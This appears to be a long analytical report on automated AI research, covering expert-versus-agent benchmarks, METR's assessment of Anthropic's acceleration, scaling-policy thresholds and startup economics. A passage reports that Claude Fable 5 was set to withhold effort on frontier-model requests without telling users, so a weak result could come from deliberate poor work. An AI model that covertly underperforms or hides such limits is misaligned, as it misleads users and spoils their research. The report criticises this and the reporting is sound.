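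For comparison, 24 experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits of 40 hours on one H100 and 120 hours overall. Some had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to study the relevant literature for 4–16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to help design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

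Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

The multiplier compares how long an expert and the model took to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, as if it had reached an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between the eight tasks. Even so, a model that only equalled the best expert at 3% of the cost would be very useful to a startup.

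The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are getting much faster at reaching results that a good researcher could reach in 40 hours, but their ability to go beyond those results is improving more slowly. The growing multiplier helps a company that wants to cut its computing bill, while a company that promises discoveries depends more on the quality of the final result.

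Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human submissions contained no new components either. About 72% of them combined known parts, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% modified an existing component. The test therefore can't show whether people are better at invention, and its results are a reason for caution in interpreting the lack of new ideas in other short contests.

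The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. In Prime Intellect's test, where a record needed eight runs, the best models were more careful about this, so clear rules may fix part of the weakness.

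### Why the results diverge

Differences between model generations explain some of the spread in results, since Opus 5.5 is newer than anything in the other tests except GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. But the tasks must also account for much of it, because the same model could do well on one test and badly on another. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to that of the best experts, but wrote both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. Fable 5 easily won the optimizer speedrun but made almost no progress in InnovationEval.

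Models did much worse when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric on four of their tasks, so that the models knew only that their work would be scored somehow. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, and they might have done worse too. The models partly made up for the missing metric by building their own test sets, but that would not have helped the rejected papers, because an agent can use a test set to check whether a detector works but not whether it is interesting enough to publish.

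InnovationEval did have a clear metric, so the models most likely did poorly because they had to find something new. On the optimizer track, a model can make most of the progress by combining dozens of published techniques, each of which saves a few steps. On InnovationEval, Epoch's baseline was already strong and the models did not know the method that would improve it, so tuning and recombining helped little. This difference also helps explain why Recursive's system could set a speedrun record without showing that it can invent methods.

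How quickly agents get feedback probably matters too. According to Bakouch, a trial on the optimizer track takes 15 to 20 minutes, and scoring in TasteVal usually takes less than ten, so an agent has time for hundreds of failed attempts. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, experts judged the agents' work only once, after it was finished. Nobody has yet varied the delay alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

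None of these tests covers models released since October 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs on more papers with Opus 5 and Fable 5. Epoch will also have to keep finding new papers, because its test stops measuring invention once the answer is in a model's training data.

All of these tests also measure agents working more or less on their own, and METR points out that people and agents together may do much better than either alone. An experienced researcher could have corrected many of the agents' worst mistakes, such as abandoning a good hypothesis after five hours, in a short conversation. For now, that makes an arrangement like Mirendil's, with one expert directing many agents, look more promising than full automation. The large labs already work in a similar way, with many more researchers and far more computing power.

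## The large labs doing the same work: Anthropic and OpenAI

The startups described so far seem to rely on models from larger developers, which are trying to automate the same work. Anthropic and OpenAI can use a new model for their own research before outsiders get access to it. They also have far more chips than the startups. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

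Anthropic is the best-measured case because METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026 trying to find out how much faster its models were improving and why.

### What METR could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is based on access to the company from August 12 to October 29. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

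Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms on which METR made its estimate. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

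METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers.

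That reason is plausible, since any startup would like to know which methods had helped Anthropic most. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, also conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers can examine part of the case for METR's estimate of the pace, but they mostly have to trust METR about the causes.

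### Twice the old rate

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. This is necessary because a benchmark that is hard enough for a 2026 model would have given nearly every 2024 model a score of zero. The index gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

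expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models of intermediate ability have scores on both old and new benchmarks, so they can be used to compare the weakest models with the strongest.

METR compared how fast ability rose in two periods, March 2024 to October 2025 and October 2025 to October 2026. It rose 1.9 times as fast in the second period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic made as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in almost 23 months at the earlier rate.

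The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

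Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning the best models get almost everything right. With the formula above, an increase from 98% to 99% raises a model's estimated ability nearly 18 times as much as an increase from 50% to 51% on the same benchmark. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore noticeably change the newest models' estimated abilities, which the recent slope depends on.

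Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Such a jump would be little help in predicting the following year. The later internal models don't fit this account, and adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

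Most of the METR team concluded, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a precise goal and a gradable result. An index of such tasks could rise quickly even if the models got no better at the kind of judgement that the two rejected AI-written papers lacked.

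### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this figure by ruling out one cause and then weighing the others.

If Anthropic had started to scale up its training runs more quickly in late 2025, its models would have improved faster without any help from AI. METR saw the figures for training compute and is confident that this did not happen. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training method uses that power, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats ability as the product of the two. The extra progress must therefore have come from better software, in the broad sense that includes data and training methods.

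It is harder to tell what produced the better software. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution and that METR had no decisive evidence on the question. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main one by October 2026. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement, so the 80% is an informed opinion based on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

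Even if the figure is right, AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. If models are improving at 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old rate, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of about 1.3 times.

Two critics think AI's share is smaller. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year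 later than OpenAI.

This explanation fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It is also compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a lab can get more out of reinforcement learning without making its total training compute grow faster. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't count against the explanation, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR would have to show that AI became the cause during 2026, and the public version of its report cannot show this.

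The other critic, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR ruled out the wrong kind of computing power. Besides its large training runs, a lab uses chips to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, the lab has good reason to double its computing power for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

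software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI's direct contribution to research labour.

Tadepalli infers this increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. Anthropic also has to buy expensive chips for experiments or divert them from training and customers, so it may have added fewer than the model assumes. And if it added them only because AI had made them more useful, AI was still the original cause. How credit is divided between AI and chips matters more to a startup, which can rent a good model but may not be able to afford a matching increase in chips.

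The same kind of model helps explain why Anthropic's staff feel much more than twice as fast. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR gave these polls little weight. But Cotra, who works at METR and was not part of the assessment, argues that researchers would have to be much more than twice as productive for models to improve twice as fast. Since training compute grew no faster than before, software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute does not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

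If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli assumes, labour would only have to double or triple to produce the same measured progress. Estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' labour therefore range from about 2 to about 10 times, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would narrow the range. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on further assumptions.

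### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

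The share of code written by AI doesn't measure who decided what to build or whether the code was worth having. People also produce more code when it takes less effort. Anthropic mentions work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs, including more than 800 fixes in April that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. METR (2026), which surveyed people in the spring about their use of AI tools, therefore separates gains in speed from gains in value. If an agent takes an hour to build a tool that would have taken an engineer a week, that task has gone 40 times as fast. But the tool was probably worth less than a week of the engineer's time, or someone would have built it already.

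Another Anthropic figure is closer to what the startups are trying to achieve. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if the 26% consists mostly of easy work or work that nobody would have done by hand. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

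Claude does best when the goal is fixed. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Mythos Preview's speedup is 13 times as large, but Anthropic's models have not improved 13 times as fast, because tuning a program like this is only a small part of the work of improving them.

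In a more open-ended experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the results of training the stronger model with weak supervision and training it on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

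Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice as better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The increase is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but the results don't show how it compares with people's, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen poorly.

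Staff surveys are the weakest part of this evidence. In March, the median of 130 research staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a real fourfold gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It considered that very unlikely.

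In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It is also hard to measure directly how much AI speeds up work. In an early-2025 trial, described by METR (2026), software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR thinks developers gained more from AI by early 2026, but could not measure the gain well. Among other problems, it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

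### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

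In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were close to saturation. The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

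The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a description of its central estimate, but it suggested a clearer answer than the company had. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

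In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate is a doubling, and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, not a proven one.

The argument against Cotra's reading is that METR did not measure quite what the policy describes. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained past rate, while METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic progressed more slowly than other developers. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, and AECI covers only tasks with checkable answers. Cotra's reading is reasonable, particularly as Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, but METR's public figures are not enough to settle the question. Anthropic could help to answer it by publishing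 the baseline it uses and its pace in each quarter since.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher in March 2028. Its intermediate goal was an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it declared that it had met the goal. The word "intern" suggests a system that takes a question from a supervisor, does the work and reports back. Such a system would be very useful, but the supervisor would still choose the question and decide whether to believe the answer, as Mirendil's researcher did with agents.

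OpenAI's published measures are harder to convert into a rate of progress than Anthropic's. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, the company says that practically all its teams use AI assistance and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. This shows how widely OpenAI uses AI, but not how much it speeds up the work, since the statement could be true even if each employee saved only ten minutes a day.

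A test drawn from OpenAI's own research is more informative. Models try to solve debugging problems like those in the company's work, and GPT-6 fails some that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging ought to suit an agent, because it can usually check whether a fix worked. The hardest bugs also matter out of proportion to their number. An intern that fixes 95 bugs out of 100 saves a lot of time, but if one of the other five has stopped a large training run, thousands of chips sit idle until a person finds it.

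OpenAI could make its progress easier to judge by publishing index scores for its internal models and the date its staff began using each one. Its pace of improvement doubled in 2024, before agents could do much research. If the pace has since risen again without faster growth in training compute, the arrival of reasoning models could not easily explain the second increase. The case that AI is speeding up AI research would then no longer depend so heavily on one company.

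## What the companies share and where they differ

Recursive, Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Weco have raised about $3.1 billion between them to do work that Anthropic and OpenAI already do with far larger staffs. The table compares the four and adds two companies with related plans: Ricursive Intelligence, which designs chips, and Ineffable Intelligence, which works on reinforcement learning.

| Company | Raised | Staff | Autonomy claimed | What it improves | Best evidence | What it offers |
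|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $650 million | Just over 25 (May) | Agents run the whole research loop towards goals that people set | Training recipes, chip code, a small model | Released files from three benchmark runs | Flint, a free coding model |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | About 20 (October) | One expert directs many agents | Coding models and the platform for building them | A large model that one researcher pretrained | Lor, free by invitation; Fern, "coming soon" in November |
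| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 43 (December) | Thousands of parallel experiments without human intervention, as a goal | Models and infrastructure | Its own count of 5,000 loops | Early results for a few partner companies |
| Weco AI | $8 million | – | Eight days of rewriting without human help | The harness | Gains on four benchmarks outside the selection | An engine that optimizes customers' code |
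| Ricursive | $335 million | Fewer than 10 (January) | AI designs the chips that train AI | Chip designs | The founders' earlier work at Google | Custom chip design |
| Ineffable | Over $1 billion | – | A model learns from its own experience | Reinforcement learning | The founder's earlier work at Google DeepMind | – |

Ricursive, which is unrelated to Recursive despite the similar name, was founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip at Google. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Google used AI to design four generations of its AI chips, and floor planning, which means arranging a chip's circuit blocks, went from months to hours. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Ricursive, reports that the company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, less than two months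 after its public launch. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, describes the plan as cutting chip design from years to weeks, so that AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. Ricursive only partly belongs with the other companies because it automates chip design, not AI research, and a factory would still need months to make each new generation of chips.

Ineffable fits this group less well because it is pursuing a way of training models rather than trying to replace the people who design the training. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, founded the company to build AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human text.

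Investors often describe more autonomy than the companies have shown. Radical Ventures' *Our Investment in Discovery Loop* says the company's systems will do research "all without human intervention", which goes well beyond what Dean has claimed. Kleiner Perkins wrote in June that models were now doing meaningful AI research, not just assisting with it, but Mirendil-Base still relied on a person's judgement. GV describes a system at Recursive that writes its own benchmarks, but in June Recursive's system worked on three benchmarks that the company's staff had chosen.

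The companies also differ in how much time and money they need to test an idea. Weco could grade 99 versions of a harness in eight days on a small company's budget. Mirendil needs a long, expensive run to be sure a new pretraining recipe works, and if the recipe fails, the company may not have the money for many more attempts.

### Five assumptions

The strategies depend on five claims, any of which could turn out false while the others held:

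- Agents can do research, including choosing questions and judging results, and not just the engineering.
- Improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.
- More research effort keeps producing worthwhile improvements.
- A small team with limited computing power can keep up with the large labs.
- A company can keep its discoveries to itself, or sell them, for long enough to earn back what they cost.

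If each of the five claims had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. The claims aren't really independent, and some companies could survive if one or two were false.

Agents have so far been much better at tuning and recombining known methods than at forming good research questions. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) cites another test, AI4AI-Bench, in which most agents did not change the core learning algorithm. If agents never overcome this weakness, Recursive would have to change its plan. Mirendil could still sell tools to experts who supply the ideas, and Weco's customers already provide their own goal and scoring script.

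The second claim matters because a gain found on a small model may shrink as models get larger. If a change cut training costs by 10% for a model with 100 million parameters, and its benefit halved with each tenfold increase in size, it would save only 1.25% at 100 billion parameters. That may not be worth the risk of changing a large run. Some discoveries, such as the optimizer Muon, keep more of their benefit, but nobody knows how common they are. A company can only find out by testing at several sizes, which uses up much of the saving from working on small models. If few gains carried over, Discovery Loop and Recursive would be affected most. Weco would be affected little, because its engine tunes a customer's program at the size the customer uses.

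The third claim matters to all the companies. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than agents multiply research effort, even an excellent research agent gives its owner only a temporary lead.

Keeping a discovery from competitors may be harder than making it. A new training method can be a few lines of code, which anyone who leaves the company can remember. Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's platform for automated research and then co-founded Mirendil to sell something similar. Secrecy also helps only if the company can use the discovery in a strong product of its own, which requires a lot of computing power. Recursive and Weco have instead published a lot, which helps them recruit and win customers but also helps their competitors.

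Mirendil avoids part of this problem by offering a platform instead of individual discoveries. But 凤凰网 describes the intended users of Mirendil-Base as researchers and engineers inside the leading AI labs, and the largest of those labs have their own tools. Weco faces a related risk. Its new harness made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's results on data-science competitions, so harnesses may become less valuable with each stronger model.

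### What $410 million of computing buys

Recursive's agreement with AWS gives a rough idea of what a well-funded startup can afford. The length of the contract and the price per chip are not public. If Recursive pays $2.50 for an hour on one GPU and spreads the money over three years, the sum is:

$410,000,000 / $2.50 = 164,000,000 GPU-hours

164,000,000 / (3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 6,200 GPUs running day and night

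The estimate would be about 10,400 GPUs at $1.50 an hour and about 3,900 at $4. Some of the money may go on storage or Amazon's own chips, and later GPUs will do more work per hour, so the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

This is a huge amount of computing for small experiments. Recursive could repeat autoresearch's five-minute experiment nearly two billion times, or make almost 55,000 attempts with 3,000 GPU-hours each, the budget in Epoch's InnovationEval. It could supply the computing for about 40 projects like Mirendil-Base.

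But 6,200 GPUs are few by the standards of a large lab. Two partners at Andreessen Horowitz write in *Investing in Mirendil* (Bornstein and Aubakirova, 2026) that training the largest models takes tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The large labs do not publish how much they spend on experiments, but a lab with 200,000 GPUs could match Recursive by setting aside about 3% of them. If it set aside 20%, it would have more than six times the computing power that Recursive's whole contract provides.

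The difference is greatest when an idea has to be tested at full scale. A three-month run on 100,000 GPUs takes 216 million GPU-hours, about a third more than Recursive's $410 million would buy. Recursive could test a method on small and medium-sized models but would need a partner, or much more money, to try it at the largest scale.

GV says Recursive's first goal is a system as capable as "50,000 PhDs". If that meant 50,000 virtual researchers working at once, eight of them would have to share each GPU, even before counting the chips needed to run the researchers themselves. They would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Fewer agents with better judgement would probably use the chips better, which is one reason research taste matters so much to these companies.

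### Relying on rivals' models

Weco ran its agents on other developers' models, and Recursive and Mirendil probably did too. This is cheap and convenient, but a large lab can raise the price, delay access or forbid this use of its models.

In June 2026, Anthropic used the system card for Claude Fable 5, a 319-page document on the model's safety properties, to announce limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's examples, which were building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure, and designing machine-learning accelerators. Anthropic said it was acting because recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it said the new limits would avoid helping those most willing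 to break that rule. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was particularly worried about Chinese rivals.

The examples closely resemble these startups' work. Mirendil's agents built a pretraining pipeline and the software to spread training over many chips, and Ricursive designs accelerators. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that small share could include most of the requests from a company like Mirendil.

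At first, Fable 5 would have held back without notifying users. This was a breach of trust for ordinary customers, and for researchers it would also have spoiled experiments. If a startup had asked Fable 5 to implement a new optimizer and it performed poorly, the team could not have known whether the idea was bad or the model had deliberately implemented it badly, and might have dropped a good idea.

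Researchers and policy experts protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but not to remove them. Anthropic also warned that the limits might block more harmless requests while it refined them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the model's openly flagged filters for cybersecurity and biology as consistent with Anthropic's views, and criticises the restriction on AI research most strongly.

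Neyshabur, Mirendil's chief executive, was among the critics. He wrote that he had been predicting this for eight months and that concentrating such capabilities slows science. He also had a commercial interest in saying so. Two weeks later, Bornstein and Aubakirova cited the Fable 5 limits as a reason to fund Mirendil, since scientists the labs turn away need another supplier. But the same limits could hurt Mirendil, which needs strong agents to build the models it wants to offer.

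In practice, the limits still allowed a lot of AI research, since Prime Intellect and Epoch could both test Fable 5 on it, though their projects were small and both groups may have had special access. Judging by the dates, most of the work on Mirendil-Base was probably also done after the limits took effect. Either Mirendil's agents ran on models without such limits, or the limits did not stop them.

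A startup that loses access to Claude can also switch to open models, which it can download and run on its own chips, so no developer can withdraw them. Bornstein and Aubakirova note that Chinese models currently fill this role, but they doubt that this will last. In Prime Intellect's test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Opus 5 but finished well behind Fable 5.

The delay before labs release a new model may hurt startups more than any formal restriction. If models' efficiency with experiments keeps doubling every three months, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a lab that uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it has agents twice as efficient as any that its customers can buy. Owning a model would protect a startup from this only if the model were nearly as good as the labs' best, which Flint is not.

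### Investors that sell chips

Several of the companies' backers also sell computing power. Nvidia has invested in Recursive, Mirendil and Ricursive, AMD's venture arm has invested in Recursive, and Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop. Mirendil lists Google, which is also a competitor through Gemini, among the investors in its Series A in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Mirendil also has a multi-year agreement to use Google's own AI chips alongside Nvidia's hardware. Simplify, a job board, dates Mirendil's deal with Google Cloud to August 6, so Google was already a supplier when it invested three months later.

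A supplier that invests in a startup can profit even if the startup fails. Suppose a chipmaker puts $50 million into a $1 billion round, and the startup then spends $600 million on that company's chips. At a gross margin of 70%, the chipmaker makes $420 million in gross profit from the sales, even if its stake in the startup becomes worthless. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of investing, because the startup would have bought some of the chips anyway, and when chips are scarce the chipmaker could have sold them to others. Still, the possibility of such sales makes an investment from Nvidia weaker evidence for a startup's thesis than the same sum from an investor that sells the startup nothing.

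Cloud providers also benefit if automated research becomes common. In the press release from Amazon (2026), Jason Bennett, who runs the AWS business for startups, said that "self-improving AI creates a compounding demand for compute", because each research loop generates the next experiment. AWS would gain from that demand even if most of the experiments produced nothing useful.

Startups benefit from these arrangements too. A chipmaker's engineers can help them use new hardware, and a supplier that has invested in them has a reason to keep supplying them during a shortage. But a startup that designs its software around one supplier's chips may find it expensive to switch. And if Google ran short of chips, it would have to choose between Mirendil and its own Gemini team.

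### The investors' case and its weaknesses

Investors argue that the large labs are committed to one approach. GV says pretraining should be complemented by "orthogonal S-curves", meaning other technologies that can still improve rapidly when gains from pretraining slow. Bornstein and Aubakirova add that research teams find it hard to automate their own jobs, and that labs have little incentive to sell their internal research platforms to competitors. A new company has no existing teams to protect and can design everything around agents.

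The labs are less conservative than this suggests. The Next Web (2026) points to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for new algorithms, and to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 had developed a method that made token generation over 20% faster. OpenAI also tracks its models' ability to help with AI research on an internal index. 虎嗅网 reports that the score rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI has not published the tasks or the formula, so the score can't be compared with any startup's results, but since OpenAI measures this skill in each new model, it is clearly trying to improve it. According to The Next Web, Recursive differs from the major labs in its organisation, because none of them has built its whole company around recursive self-improvement.

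Investors also argue that talent is scarce, and here they have a strong case. Few people have led the training of a leading model, and these startups have attracted several of them. But the companies intend to make such people less necessary. If they succeed, a large lab could buy or build similar agents and would no longer need to hire the same experts. Mirendil's reported valuation of about $250 million per employee therefore makes the most sense if the founders' skills stay scarce for years while agents take over nearly all the other work.

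An investor who writes as metacriticcapital makes the most detailed argument that cheap experiments are enough. *Recursive self-improvement* describes a cycle in which agents first make an existing model cheaper to run, an easier goal than making it smarter because they can check the result. The developer then spends the savings on longer reasoning, which improves the answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model to reach those better answers with less reasoning, and the cycle starts again. Metacriticcapital expects the cost of a fixed level of ability to keep falling by 70–90% a year. A thousandfold reduction would take three years at 90% and nearly six at 70%.

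The mechanism is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. It doesn't give startups an advantage, because a large lab can run the same cycle with better models and more chips. Metacriticcapital also admits that agents are poor at creating new things, worries that benchmarks may keep improving with little connection to reality, and answers "maybe" when asking whether there will be enough interesting things left to discover.

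Some of the startups' supporters undermine the case for a cheap approach. Radical Ventures says that automating the scientific method will require leading models on the largest computing systems. According to 杨, Mirendil expects computing power, data and researchers' judgement to replace skilled labour as the main constraints on AI development. If computing power becomes more important as labour becomes cheaper, the companies with the most chips should gain the most from automation.

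Bornstein and Aubakirova offer Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, as an example of a small company that caught up. It began by using other developers' models, then built its own on top of open ones, and now pretrains leading models at SpaceX. Cursor shows that a company can become less dependent on its rivals, but it came to pretrain leading models with a much larger company's resources. Recursive, Mirendil or Discovery Loop might likewise join a large lab or cloud provider once they have something worth buying.

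That possibility also helps explain why investors can reasonably fund a plan that will probably fail. Ignoring later dilution and the time value of money, Mirendil's reported $5 billion valuation would be fair if the company had a 5% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing.

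## Whether more research effort keeps paying off

All of these companies assume that more research effort will keep producing worthwhile improvements. The history of other fields gives some reason for doubt. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry kept doubling density about every two years by hiring more and more researchers.

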